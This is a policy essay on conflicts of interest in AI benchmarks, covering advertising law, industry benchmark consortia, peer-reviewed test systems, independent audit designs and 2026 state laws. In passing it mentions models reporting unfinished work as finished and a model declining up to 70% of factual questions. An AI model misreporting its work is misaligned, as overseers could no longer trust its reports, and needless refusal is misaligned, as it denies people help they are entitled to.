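OpenAI made its main conflict public when it included its own model's score in its announcement of the benchmark. The missing information is mostly about private agreements and preparation, and OpenAI could supply much of it in a few sentences. If nobody had a veto and no model team saw the selection early, OpenAI would lose nothing by saying so and would remove two grounds for suspicion.

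A statement like this needs a date and regular updates. The maker's rank matters most when the maker decides to start an audit, publishes the findings and recommends a replacement, which may happen months apart. A rank recorded only at launch would not have shown OpenAI's position at the time of either of its 2026 audits.

A disclosure form may also go unused. Reuel and colleagues note that developers and researchers have rarely adopted new documentation forms widely, partly because filling them in by hand repeats work they have already done. Their own system therefore focuses on information likely to appear in published material. That solution cannot work here, because nobody has published the most important entries. A more realistic approach would be to limit the form to seven fields and require it only from organisations that compete on the benchmark or take money from a competitor. A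 university group with neither connection could say so in one line.

Even a complete disclosure leaves readers to decide how much to discount a score, and experiments in other fields give reason to doubt that they do this well. False disclosures also need to carry some consequence, which advertising law may already provide for companies that use benchmarks to sell their models.

### What advertising law already requires

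The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices. Its Endorsement Guides, last revised in 2023, explain how the ban applies when an advertiser relies on someone else's opinion or findings. The advertiser must clearly disclose any connection that "might materially affect the weight or credibility of the endorsement" and that the audience would not expect.

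One example in the Guides closely resembles a sponsored benchmark. In it, a drug company pays a substantial share of the cost of research on its product, an outside organisation designs and conducts the study, and the company advertises the results as that organisation's findings. The FTC says the advertisement should disclose the payment, even though the outside organisation controlled the work. By the same reasoning, a developer that pays for a benchmark and advertises the benchmark maker's findings should disclose that it paid.

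The example fits some benchmark claims better than others. An endorsement must appear to come from someone other than the advertiser. OpenAI ran the December 2024 test of o3 itself, so it could argue that it was reporting its own result, not an endorsement. That argument would be weaker if a developer's launch page quoted a score measured by an outside evaluator, or if the developer called a ranking independent there while being a client of the ranking firm.

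The Guides are the FTC's interpretation of the law and carry no penalties of their own. A binding 2024 rule, which does carry penalties, forbids a business from presenting an organisation it controls as an independent reviewer of products that include its own. The rule would cover a developer that secretly controlled a ranking website, but probably not one that had only funded a benchmark.

Advertisers must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. Under the FTC's 1984 policy statement on substantiation, a company that says tests prove something must have tests that do prove it. A benchmark score therefore supports the claim that a model got that score under the stated conditions, but it may not support calling the model "the best coding model", especially if the developer gave it more attempts or more computing power than rival models. An advertisement can also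 give a misleading overall impression even when every number in it is correct. If a developer tests one version of a model and sells a weaker one under the same name, the score does not support a claim about the product on sale.

The FTC has applied these rules to AI companies' claims about accuracy. In 2025 it took action against Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, the tool was 53% accurate on general-purpose text in independent testing. In a 2024 case, the FTC said IntelliVision lacked evidence for its claims that its facial recognition software was among the most accurate on the market and free of racial and gender bias. The FTC does not appear to have publicly challenged a language-model developer's score on a shared benchmark, or treated payment for such a benchmark as a connection that the developer had to disclose.

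Advertising law would be harder to apply to a developer's audits than to its promotions. A post explaining why a benchmark's tests are faulty may help the developer commercially, but it does not directly advertise a product, and its technical findings may be right.

Competitors can act without the FTC. The Lanham Act, a federal law on trademarks and false advertising, lets a company sue over a rival's misleading claims. When the rival has claimed that tests prove its product is better, courts have allowed the suing company to win by showing that the tests do not prove it. AI developers have the expertise to bring such a case and a lot of money at stake. But a developer that sued over a rival's harness or choice of benchmarks would have to defend its own launch charts in the same case.

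## The case for benchmarks governed jointly by rivals

Since 1988, rival computer and database companies have written benchmark tests together, inspected one another's results and voted on disputes. This is cheaper than challenging another developer's benchmark claims in court, which is slow and expensive.

Supporters of joint governance rely on the members' competing interests and don't expect any member to be impartial. If OpenAI studies the tasks that its models fail and Anthropic studies the tasks that Claude fails, each will find faults in the benchmark that the other had no reason to look for.

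Rivals check each other only where their interests differ, so joint governance leaves some tasks unchecked. Suppose model A solves 70 of 100 tasks and model B solves 75. Both must solve at least 45 of the same tasks, and neither developer gains much by asking whether the tests for those are too lax.

### How three computing consortia police their members

The Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) tests database systems and reports how much work each handles and what it costs. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) is best known for SPEC CPU, which times a processor on a set of real programs. MLCommons runs MLPerf, which measures how fast computers train and run AI models. An MLPerf score describes the hardware and software and has little to do with the model's ability.

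The companies that compete on these tests also govern them. AMD, Intel, Nvidia and Arm back SPEC, as do server makers such as Dell and HPE, according to heise online's *Most important server CPU benchmark gets an update after 9 years*.

The three consortia check results differently. A company that wants to publish a TPC result must first hire a TPC-certified auditor. It then releases a full disclosure report, with the configuration, settings and prices, so that a rival can repeat the test. Rivals have 60 days to challenge the result. SPEC CPU has no independent auditor. In its rules for the 2026 version, SPEC assumes that testers are honest and encourages members to review each other's results. Companies submit MLPerf results by a common deadline, examine one another's submissions and file objections before anything is published. MLCommons also audits a few submissions, some chosen at random.

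| | TPC | SPEC CPU | MLPerf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who votes | Member companies | Members that do enough work on the committee | Members of the working group |
| Who pays | Members pay dues, and the tested company pays its auditor | Members pay dues | Members pay dues |
| Who sees results before publication | The auditor | The committee, usually for two weeks | Other companies submitting in the same round |
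| Who decides a challenge | A technical board advises, and the members' council rules | The committee, then the steering committee, then the board | The submitters' review group. For advertising, MLCommons officials, then the working group |
| Penalties | Withdrawal of the result, reprimand or fine | "NC" (non-compliant) in place of the score | Correction, public statement, ban on submitting or a permanent non-compliant mark |

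SPEC's procedures let rivals see sensitive information but limit how soon they can exploit it. Under SPEC's (2024) policies for its Open Systems Group, the committee chair assigns each submission a lead reviewer, who should not be a supplier of the technology behind the result. Everyone else on the committee can also read the submission, so Intel's engineers may see how a rival tuned its machine before customers do. They can try to beat the score immediately, but they can't use a new technique learned from the submission until at least a day after the normal review and publication period.

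If the committee votes that a submission breaks the rules, the company can appeal twice, and it can withdraw the result at any point. If a published result turns out to break the rules, SPEC keeps the page but replaces the numbers with "NC", gives the reason at the top and lets the company add a note about how it has fixed the problem. Committees decide by either a simple majority or more than two-thirds of the votes cast.

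Companies may also publish SPEC CPU scores without review. Any member can then demand the raw files. The company must hand them over within ten working days, and they immediately become public.

### SPEC's ruling on Intel's compiler

In February 2024 SPEC ruled against an optimisation in a compiler from Intel, one of SPEC's largest members. SPEC distributes its test programs as source code, which each tester compiles into runnable programs. The optimisation sped up one of the ten programs in the integer suite, a tool for converting XML documents into other formats. SPEC found that the compiler relied on prior knowledge of the benchmark's code and data, and that the optimisation had "narrow applicability" elsewhere.

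ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024) reproduced the note SPEC added to the affected results. Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* counted more than 2,600 such results and cited an estimate by the website Phoronix that the optimisation could raise the overall integer score by 9%. The overall score is the geometric mean of ten programs' results, so one program would have to run about 2.4 times as fast to raise it by 9% on its own (1.09 to the tenth power is 2.37).

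ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* compared an HPE server that used the old compiler with a Dell server that had a newer, slightly faster Intel chip and a compiler without the optimisation. The Dell server scored higher on nine of the ten programs but markedly lower on the XML tool. The servers differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the compiler's effect, but the XML result is hard to explain without the change of compiler.

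The case is good evidence that a consortium will rule against a powerful member, but weaker evidence that rivals catch cheating early. Most of the affected results dated from 2022, and SPEC added its notes only after Intel had removed the optimisation. SPEC's reviewers had let thousands of results through, probably because they could see which compiler a tester had used but could not easily see what it did internally. SPEC did not say in the note who discovered the problem, so it may not have been a competitor.

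The penalty was also mild. SPEC stopped accepting results that used the optimisation but left the old ones in its database "for historical reference", so the word "invalidates" in the Tom's Hardware headline is too strong. Much of the embarrassment fell on server makers such as Dell and HPE, which had only used Intel's compiler.

SPEC's 2026 rules ban "benchmark specials", techniques so narrowly tuned to a SPEC program that they would not reasonably help independent software. A company can defend a technique by showing that it speeds up at least one independent, real-world program by more than 1.75%, comparing the median of ten runs with the technique on and off. If a rival shows, for example, that the compiler recognises the benchmark by name, that defence is not enough, and the committee weighs broader evidence of whether the technique is useful elsewhere.

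### Rules that would suit language models

Advertising rules would transfer most easily to AI benchmarks. SPEC (2026) requires a company that advertises a score to give its source, the date it retrieved the data and the basis of any comparison. Claiming the best performance "among industry-leading servers" breaks the rules because nobody can tell which servers count. "The best frontier coding model" would fail for the same reason. But SPEC does not require the basis to be sensible, so a company may claim the best score among machines with Art Deco paint if it states that basis.

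MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* are stricter about scores that nobody has reviewed. A company must print "unverified" next to each one. Anyone can report a violation, and the company must remove the offending material within three business days of notice from MLCommons. MLCommons has this power partly because it owns the MLPerf trademark. A joint body for language models would also need to own its benchmark's name, or a developer could ignore the rules and keep quoting scores.

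SPEC also requires that customers be able to buy what the company tested, generally within three months of the score's first publication. OpenAI announced o3's FrontierMath score in December 2024 and released the model almost four months later, in a different version from the one it had tested. Under SPEC's rules, OpenAI would have missed the deadline and had to label the December score as an estimate.

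SPEC's procedures for changing and retiring a benchmark would also work for AI benchmarks, and they are directly relevant to OpenAI's audits. If even one SPEC committee member votes that a code change could affect scores, the committee needs the steering committee's approval to release it. SPEC warns that many small changes, each within the normal variation between runs, can add up to a real difference. A series of correct repairs that all help one model is a similar problem, and rival developers would have a reason to object.

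SPEC needs more than two-thirds of the votes on its steering committee to retire a benchmark. It then normally accepts results for another three to twelve months, and it may require companies to report the old and new benchmarks side by side for part of that time. If rivals had jointly owned SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI could still have published its criticism the day before it released GPT-5.6 Sol, but it could not have retired the benchmark by itself. However, a committee might have kept using the faulty test until winter, whereas Artificial Analysis dropped it in June 2026 without asking anyone.

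### Where the analogy breaks down

Keeping the test secret is the hardest part of joint governance. SPEC members can inspect and rerun each other's work because they all have the test programs. If ten developers reviewed FrontierMath in the same way, all ten would see its hidden problems. Equal access would remove OpenAI's advantage, but every developer could then tune its models to the test. The members could let neutral staff hold the answers and do the reviewing, but they would then lose the scrutiny by competitors that was the reason for a joint body.

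Rivals also can't inspect training data. A SPEC reviewer can switch off a compiler's optimisation, run the program again and measure the difference. The equivalent for a language model would be to retrain it without the suspect examples, which only its developer could do and which would be very expensive for a large model. Members could instead test the model on new tasks of the same kind. A much lower score would suggest that the developer had tuned the model to the old tasks, unless the new ones were harder.

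Speed is another concern, since SPEC took nine years to replace its previous CPU suite, while leading AI benchmarks often saturate within two. The two-week review could fit before a launch, because a developer usually has a finished model before launch day and SPEC lets companies hold a reviewed result until they announce the product. But rivals would see the scores of an unreleased model. Chip companies accept this because they have worked under the same confidentiality rules for decades, but AI developers that release models weeks apart might not accept it.

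Fixed rounds of testing, as in MLPerf, would put the models on equal terms. A developer that missed the deadline could publish an "unverified" score and wait for the next round. But if rounds came every three months, some models would be out of date by the time they got an official score.

### Tests that suit every member

Members can also share interests. They might all prefer a benchmark on which scores rise every year to one that counts how often their models report unfinished work as finished. No member would gain by exposing that the benchmark leaves out this count if its own model did as badly as the others.

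SPEC openly allows companies to keep weak scores out of the first published results on a new benchmark. A committee may use "blind submission" for these results. For 24 hours after the deadline, only the companies that submitted results can see them, and any company can withdraw a score that looks weak beside the others. SPEC keeps no record of the withdrawn scores in its results database. The procedure is meant to encourage companies to take part, and without it there might be fewer results to publish. But the most embarrassing entries may be missing from the launch table.

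Outsiders can't easily judge the choice of tests either. Heise reports that SPEC dropped the 3D program Blender and a video encoder from its 2026 suite without replacing them. SPEC may have had good technical reasons, but it keeps the content of its meetings confidential, so outsiders can't check who argued for what.

Even members sometimes conclude that the balance has failed. In 2011 AMD left BAPCo, a consortium that makes the SYSmark test for office computers. AMD argued that the new version gave too little weight to work done by graphics chips, where it was stronger than Intel. BAPCo replied that AMD had supported most of the steps in developing that version. AMD's complaint was self-interested, but a company can support most of a test and still be outvoted on the part that matters to it.

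Competition law limits what members can agree on. SPEC, for example, bans discussion of prices at its meetings. AI developers could probably agree on how to run a coding test with little difficulty, but agreeing to hold back models until rivals had reviewed them would be much riskier.

For small organisations, the work is a bigger obstacle than the fees. SPEC's *Joining the Open Systems Group* lists a $2,500 joining fee and annual dues of $9,500, or $1,500 and $1,000 for universities and non-profits. To keep a vote on a committee, a member should also contribute about 48 person-hours a month, not counting tests of its own products. At an assumed $100 an hour, those 576 hours a year would cost $57,600, about six times the full dues.

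Universities can earn a vote on a SPEC committee, but as associates they can't vote in general elections or run for the steering committee, which approves new benchmarks and retires old ones. A joint body for language models should reserve steering-committee seats for people with no model in the ranking, because only they have a reason to question a test that inflates every model's score. It could also let experts write or check tasks instead of paying dues.

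Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are the easiest for rivals to check, because a reviewer can run an exact copy in a sealed environment without sending secret questions to the developer. But under MLPerf's rules, only members and approved test partners can submit results for review. If a language-model body copied that rule, a small open-model developer that could not join would have to call its scores "unverified".

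### Attempts in AI

MLCommons has already applied its joint method to language model safety. Its AILuminate benchmark, released in December 2024, tests whether models give dangerous answers to about 24,000 prompts in 12 hazard categories. Companies and academics developed it together, and MLCommons keeps half the prompts hidden for official tests. The benchmark measures safety, so it does not replace the coding and mathematics rankings that developers advertise.

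*Benchmarking is Broken* proposes PeerBench, a more open system that has a prototype. Anyone with verifiable credentials can write private tests. The writer first submits a cryptographic fingerprint of the test, so that no one can secretly change the questions after seeing how models do. Registered models then answer, and at least three randomly assigned reviewers rate the test's quality from −1 to 2. When PeerBench retires a test, it publishes the questions, answers and reviews and never uses the test again. Writers and reviewers put down a deposit that they can lose for misconduct.

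A test's weight in the ranking depends on its quality and its writer's reputation:

weight = max(0, 0.7 × quality + 0.3 × min(2, reputation/100))

A test that reviewers rate 0 still gets a weight of 0.6 if its writer has a reputation of 200. A newcomer with no reputation needs a rating of almost 0.9 to match that. Reviewers earn their reputation by agreeing with the consensus. This may discourage careless or dishonest reviews, but it also penalises a reviewer who notices a bias that everyone else missed. If most reviewers worked for large developers, the formula would strengthen their shared view of what makes a good test.

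PeerBench also involves a trade-off between fairness and speed. The fairest method is to write the tests before any of the models come out, run every model on them at the same time and then discard them. The prototype instead scores each model when it arrives. Testing one model may therefore reveal questions to its developer that the developer's next model will face, unless those tests have been retired by then. The proposal suggests NIST, MLCommons or a new non-profit as host, with modest submission fees and public money to help academics take part.

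OpenAI and Anthropic tried a simpler arrangement in the summer of 2025, when each ran its internal safety tests on the other's publicly available models with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. Both published their findings that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved about as well as its own models or better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined far less often but made more mistakes.

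That last result shows how much a model's ranking depends on who writes the scoring rules. A model that guesses will beat one that declines to answer unless the penalty for wrong answers is large enough. A consortium would have had to agree on that penalty before either company saw the scores. OpenAI and Anthropic each kept control of their own tests, and neither could appeal to anyone if it thought the other's tests were unfair.

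## The case for separating the roles by rule

When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, nobody outside the two companies could settle a disagreement about a test. Supporters of separation would leave such decisions to people with no model in the ranking, and would bar some combinations of roles outright. For instance, a developer competing on a benchmark could not also decide which of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

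Supporters of separating the roles base their argument on decisions that outsiders cannot see. A developer's auditors choose which failures to read first, when to stop looking and whether to publish anything. Readers of the finished audit don't learn which other audits the developer started and dropped. If the developer discloses that it has a model in the ranking, readers know to be careful, but they still can't work out how many points to take off its score. Technical safeguards restrict only the decisions their designers thought of, and a consortium catches only the problems that some member gains by exposing. Supporters therefore want the remaining judgements made by someone who has nothing to gain from the result.

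The strength of this argument depends on how much of the benchmark stays hidden. Anyone can audit all 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, as Aggarwal and Hu did, so OpenAI's choice of tasks matters less once others have repeated the work. Outsiders can't audit FrontierMath's secret problems. The argument also assumes that people without a stake will look hard enough for faults. A rival has a commercial reason to search for them, whereas a neutral auditor may do only what the contract requires.

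### Two designs for independent audits

The two most detailed designs are for company audits and contain little about benchmarks. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose giving outside auditors access to confidential records, model internals and staff so they can verify leading developers' claims about safety and security. They argue that publishing more information cannot replace such audits, because developers have good reasons to keep many details secret and the rest often takes an expert to interpret.

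Auditors would have to disclose financial relationships, and people who move between developers and auditing firms would observe a cooling-off period. This would keep former developer employees from judging their own recent work. Auditors would also have to wait before joining a developer, because an auditor who hopes for a job at a company has a reason to go easy on it.

Standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. Shopping can distort the result even when every auditor is honest. Suppose three auditors each have an independent 30% chance of reaching a conclusion the developer likes. A developer that consults all three in private and publishes only one report has about a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³) of getting at least one it likes.

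Under this design, auditors set their own criteria instead of confirming the ones a company has picked. The company can correct factual errors but cannot press for different conclusions. A non-profit "auditor of auditors" could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say over the non-profit's standards. In an appendix, Brundage and colleagues discuss the risks of having the audited company pay for its audit, as well as the alternatives, and call for urgent work on payment models that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

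Kalkar and colleagues set out one such model in detail. Their subject is the independent verification organisation (IVO), an evaluator that an official body has designated to check AI systems, and they divide the work according to four principles:

- Evaluators supply evidence, and regulators, courts, insurers and buyers decide what to do about it.
- The people who write the rules do not apply them.
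- The people who apply the rules do not police themselves, so a separate body designates evaluators and reviews their work.
- The companies that pay for evaluations do not control them.

To carry out the last principle, a law would require companies to pay fees in advance into a common fund, scaled to how much evaluation they are likely to need. The fund's administrator would then invite bids, and neither companies nor evaluators would have any role in its governance. Each bidder would submit a plan stating the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence required. A committee would discard inadequate plans before comparing prices, and it could rotate work among qualified bidders. The company could object to the chosen evaluator only by documenting a conflict of interest or a missing qualification.

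The evaluator earns its fee in stages, for example when it finishes collecting data, when it hands over evidence that others can inspect, and when it delivers the final assessment. It gets no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more failures. The administrator never sees the findings, so it cannot favour evaluators whose conclusions it likes. If the company disputes a finding, a second group of evaluators reviews it, paid from a reserve that neither the companies nor the original evaluator can block.

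Kalkar and colleagues also endorse an earlier proposal that individuals step aside if they or their immediate family hold shares in the company under evaluation. That rule would apply to the evaluator in Bak-Coleman's example who gave his shares to his sister, if siblings count as immediate family. A cooling-off period is the better remedy for the job offer, which the rule would not cover.

### What the designs borrow from accounting

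Both designs draw on US regulation of company accounts. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the collapse of the energy company Enron. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned slightly more from selling Enron consulting and other services than from auditing it, so an honest audit put that other income at risk. The act bars auditors from selling certain other services, such as bookkeeping and the design of financial systems, to companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues apply the same logic to AI, saying evaluators should not sell advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate.

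In benchmarking, the nearest equivalent to consulting is selling training data or custom test problems to a developer. A company that depends on those sales has a reason not to upset the developer, even if the developer pays nothing for the audit.

The same act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects auditing firms. Public companies and securities brokers must pay fees to support it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approves its budget. Kalkar and colleagues cite these fees as a precedent for their fund. The fees show that a government can make an industry pay for its own supervision, but they are not a precedent for the other half of the plan, in which an administrator assigns the auditors. Each company still hires and pays its own auditor.

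Drug regulation comes closer to separating the roles. Since 1992, pharmaceutical companies have paid fees that fund the US Food and Drug Administration's review of their clinical trials, and a company cannot take its application to a more lenient reviewer. But the companies still run the trials themselves, so they produce much of the evidence the agency reviews.

Voluntary funds are easier to set up but weaker. Meta put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust to pay for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against decisions to remove or keep posts on the company's platforms. The trust holds the board members' contracts, so Meta cannot dismiss a member directly. But the board needs Meta to top up the trust from time to time, which gives the company some influence over whether the board survives.

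### The law in December 2026

California's governor signed two AI auditing laws on 9 September 2026. The first, SB 813, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating IVOs. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the company being assessed must not control the IVO, and the IVO must not depend on the company for its operations or management. The company may still pay the IVO at reasonable market rates, as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the results. Developers don't have to hire an IVO. A developer that does can choose which one, which Kalkar and colleagues' fourth principle would forbid.

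The second law, AB 1405, sets up a register of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from doing the audits it covers. Under the text reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor may not accept an audit if a financial, business or employment interest would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. It also may not evaluate a system or assessment that it materially designed for the company being audited, or assign anyone to the audit who was responsible for its subject as an employee of that company within the previous 12 months.

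The legislature also weakened AB 1405's cooling-off period for auditors who want to work for a company they have audited. Earlier versions of the bill barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars an individual auditor from seeking or accepting such a job only while the audit is under way, so the auditor can apply as soon as it ends.

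Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which passed the state House 110–0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). From 2028, developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train the largest models must hire an outside auditor every year. As in California, the developer picks the auditor. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) explains that neither may have a financial interest in the other. The audit covers the developer's framework for catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone to make a weapon of mass destruction. The developer must publish a high-level summary of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

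The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators assess their most capable models for systemic risks, such as help with cyberattacks. The code makes exceptions for models similarly safe to one already assessed, and when the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and not found one.

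As of October 2026, Congress had two proposals before it, both about catastrophic risk. Under the FRONTIER AI Act, evaluators licensed through the Department of Commerce would assess very large developers every six months. A discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act also provides for audits twice a year, by evaluators licensed by a federal AI standards centre. The draft would protect evaluators from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct, and would override some state laws. Connecticut has authorised a pilot with up to five IVOs, and Ohio is considering a voluntary licence that the state could revoke if an evaluator lost its independence.

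None of these laws and proposals appears to cover a developer that audits or promotes a capability benchmark. AB 1405 defines an AI auditor as someone who assesses an AI system or model on behalf of a third party, and it applies only to audits of the controls needed to comply with California law. When OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, it assessed a set of test problems on its own behalf. The rule against evaluating one's own work would cover OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI had helped build, if the rule extended to benchmarks.

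Benchmarks could still come up indirectly. Under SB 813, an organisation applying to become an IVO must list the benchmarks it proposes to use. SB 813 does not expressly bar it from testing a developer's model on that developer's own benchmark, though the agency could add that restriction to its criteria. In Illinois, an auditor might find that a developer's safety framework relies on a faulty benchmark. But DLA Piper (2026) describes the audit as a check of compliance with the section on frameworks, so a developer that promised to use a poor benchmark and then used it might pass.

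### Which roles one organisation could combine

Neither Brundage and colleagues nor Kalkar and colleagues propose rules for capability benchmarks. The table extends their principles to the five roles, and someone else could reasonably set a few of the rules differently. Recusal means that an organisation keeps a role but stays out of particular decisions. An organisation with three or more roles must satisfy the rule for each pair of its roles.

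| Roles in one organisation | Rule | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Designer and owner | Allowed | Someone has to maintain the benchmark after release |
| Designer and promoter | Allowed | It states that it made the benchmark |
| Owner and promoter | Allowed | It states that it controls the benchmark |
| Competitor and promoter | Allowed for its own scores | It leaves it to others to tell the field which benchmark to adopt or drop |
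| Designer and competitor | Only with recusal | It may give money or draft tasks, but others choose the final set |
| Designer and auditor | Only with recusal | People who wrote a task do not rule on whether it is broken |
| Owner and auditor | Only with recusal | Someone else picks the auditing staff, and their findings appear unedited |
| Auditor and promoter | Only with recusal | It does not recommend a benchmark that it makes or sells |
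| Owner and competitor | Never | It would see hidden answers, or control corrections and retirement |
| Auditor and competitor | Never | It would decide which failures count, including its own |

The rule would bar a competitor only from being the benchmark's official auditor, the organisation whose findings the benchmark's owner acts on. OpenAI could still study a benchmark and publish every fault it found. A US law against such criticism would probably violate the First Amendment, and it would also suppress useful evidence. OpenAI's findings would have the same standing as those of Anthropic or an anonymous commenter, and the official auditor would check them all.

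These rules would not need a new law. A benchmark's owner could write them into the terms for using its name, much as MLCommons uses the MLPerf trademark to police advertising. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits of the AI companies they buy from, and a government buyer could also disregard scores from any benchmark that a competitor owns. FrontierMath would have failed that test, and so would GDPval until OpenAI handed it to someone else.

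Separating the roles would still allow some of the conduct in the earlier cases. As a competitor and promoter, Anthropic could still have quoted its leading scores on Verified and Pro without mentioning the criticism of either benchmark. Separation takes decisions away from developers but does not require them to disclose criticism of a benchmark they lead, so a disclosure rule would still be necessary.

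### SWE-bench Verified under these rules

Under these rules, OpenAI could have helped make SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by reporting that the original tests rejected valid fixes and by paying for the 93 reviewers. The academic SWE-bench team or another neutral body would have chosen the final 500 problems without seeing how GPT-4o had done on them. The result might have been much the same, because OpenAI's fixed rule for excluding problems and its published ratings had already limited its discretion.

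The rules would have made more difference in February 2026. OpenAI designed its audit, chose the sample using its own o3 model, decided what counted as a serious fault and recommended a successor on which it was slightly ahead. Under the rules, OpenAI would have sent its evidence to the benchmark's owner. A fund administrator would then have appointed an auditor, and the owner would have decided whether to repair or retire the benchmark.

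Finding an independent auditor would have been difficult. Epoch AI knows the benchmark well, but OpenAI had bought 300 mathematics problems from it. Scale AI made SWE-Bench Pro, the most likely replacement. Datacurve does business with AI developers and was about to launch its own benchmark. The team behind Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard has no model to sell, but SWE-bench came largely from Princeton. The best choice would probably have been a software engineering group at an unconnected university, with money to hire professional programmers.

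The audit need not have cost much. Aggarwal and Hu's screening later flagged 117 of the 500 problems. If three engineers had each spent an hour on every flagged problem and on a random 100 of the rest, the work would have taken 651 hours and cost just under $100,000 at an assumed $150 an hour. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could have split the bill equally, each paying about $33,000 regardless of what the auditor found. The random 100 would also have given a rough idea of how common faults were among the problems that models usually pass, which OpenAI's audit did not examine.

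An outside auditor would have missed some evidence without OpenAI's cooperation. The best evidence of contamination in the `edit_only` task was GPT-5.2's written reasoning, which OpenAI could read in full, while outsiders normally see at most a summary. Kalkar and colleagues propose letting an arbitrator decide disputes over access, and treating "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding so that a company could not pass by withholding records. A benchmark's auditor could then report that it could not check a particular developer's model for contamination.

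A neutral auditor might well have agreed with OpenAI about Verified, given what Aggarwal and Hu later found, but it would have had no reason to prefer Pro. If it had reviewed a random sample of Pro's tasks before recommending the benchmark, it would probably have found the faults OpenAI acknowledged in July.

### Too few experts, and too slow

Auditors are hard to find for benchmarks in general, not just for Verified. Kalkar and colleagues concede that few people are qualified to evaluate AI systems and that many of them already work for developers as staff or contractors. Strict rules would shrink this pool further, and could leave the work to people who are independent because they know little about AI.

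This objection is serious for separate audits of companies, which require people who understand how developers train and secure their models. It is weaker for benchmarks. A good programmer can judge whether a test requires an unstated function name, and millions of programmers have never worked for an AI developer. OpenAI itself hired ordinary Python developers in 2024. Qualified auditors are harder to find for research mathematics, since only a few specialists may be able to check a given FrontierMath problem. A rule could apply to individuals there, so that a mathematician who had consulted for OpenAI would take no part in decisions about its models' scores but could still check other people's proofs.

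Kalkar and colleagues also propose designating evaluators for particular kinds of work, letting small evaluators bid together and giving grants to newcomers. Those measures should enlarge the pool of evaluators, but this would take years.

Slowness is a greater weakness. Leading developers release a new model about every two months on average, according to a figure that Kalkar and colleagues cite. If the administrator took a month to collect bids, the auditor two months to audit the benchmark and the developers another month to respond, two new models might come out before the audit did. Meanwhile, buyers would be comparing models on a test that people already suspected was faulty.

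An owner can shorten the process by appointing an auditor for the year ahead, and can mark all scores "under review" as soon as it receives a credible complaint. The present arrangement can be slow too. OpenAI delayed withdrawing its recommendation of Pro, while Artificial Analysis dropped Pro sooner with no formal procedure. This suggests that many small organisations free to drop a bad benchmark may be faster than one official auditor.

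### Paying for the new bodies and keeping them honest

Auditing one benchmark is cheap, but the institutions around it may be expensive. Kalkar and colleagues' design needs, in addition to evaluators, a designation body, a fund administrator with its allocation committee, certification and standards bodies, institutions that validate methods, an arbitrator, and panels to hear disputes. Many of these do not exist yet. Creating them may be worthwhile to find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, but it would be far out of proportion for a benchmark of 500 programming problems.

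A much simpler system could work for benchmarks. A foundation or university could hold the money for a dozen benchmarks, keep a list of auditors and pick one at random from those with no conflict of interest. This would give up the careful comparison of bids, but random selection costs little and is hard for anyone to influence.

Business groups also worry about duplicated rules. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both California laws because the state would have its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. A rule in a benchmark owner's terms of use avoids this problem because the same terms apply everywhere.

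New oversight bodies can also fall under the influence of the companies they oversee. Under SB 813, California's agency must convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies to advise it on the criteria for IVOs. The agency needs the engineers' knowledge, but the criteria will affect their employers. OpenAI supported both California laws and the one in Illinois. Its support may reflect a sincere wish for outside checks, a preference for rules that let it choose its own auditor, or both.

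Evaluators have their own interests, since compulsory audits would bring them work and influence. Some contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and all four members of Kalkar's team belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation. An auditor that depends on a fund for its income may also start to recommend unnecessary audits. Kalkar and colleagues deal with part of this by not paying evaluators more for finding more failures, by having an outside body review a random sample of each evaluator's work, and by publishing the fund's accounts every year. A benchmark auditor could also publish its verdict on every task, so that rivals and academics could check its work.

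Contributions to a benchmark fund would almost certainly have to be voluntary, so the fund would lack the protection that compulsory fees give against a company threatening to stop paying. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google supplied most of the money, losing one of them could severely damage the fund. An endowment paid in advance would help, as would a rule barring developers that leave from using the benchmark's official name in their advertising.

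### Benchmarks that developers might stop making

Developers may respond to separation by publishing fewer benchmarks. OpenAI spent heavily on GDPval and PaperBench, which it could also use in its own work. If publishing a test meant giving up control of it, OpenAI would have less reason to publish and could keep the test private. The public would then lose a benchmark on which a competitor's model, Claude, came first.

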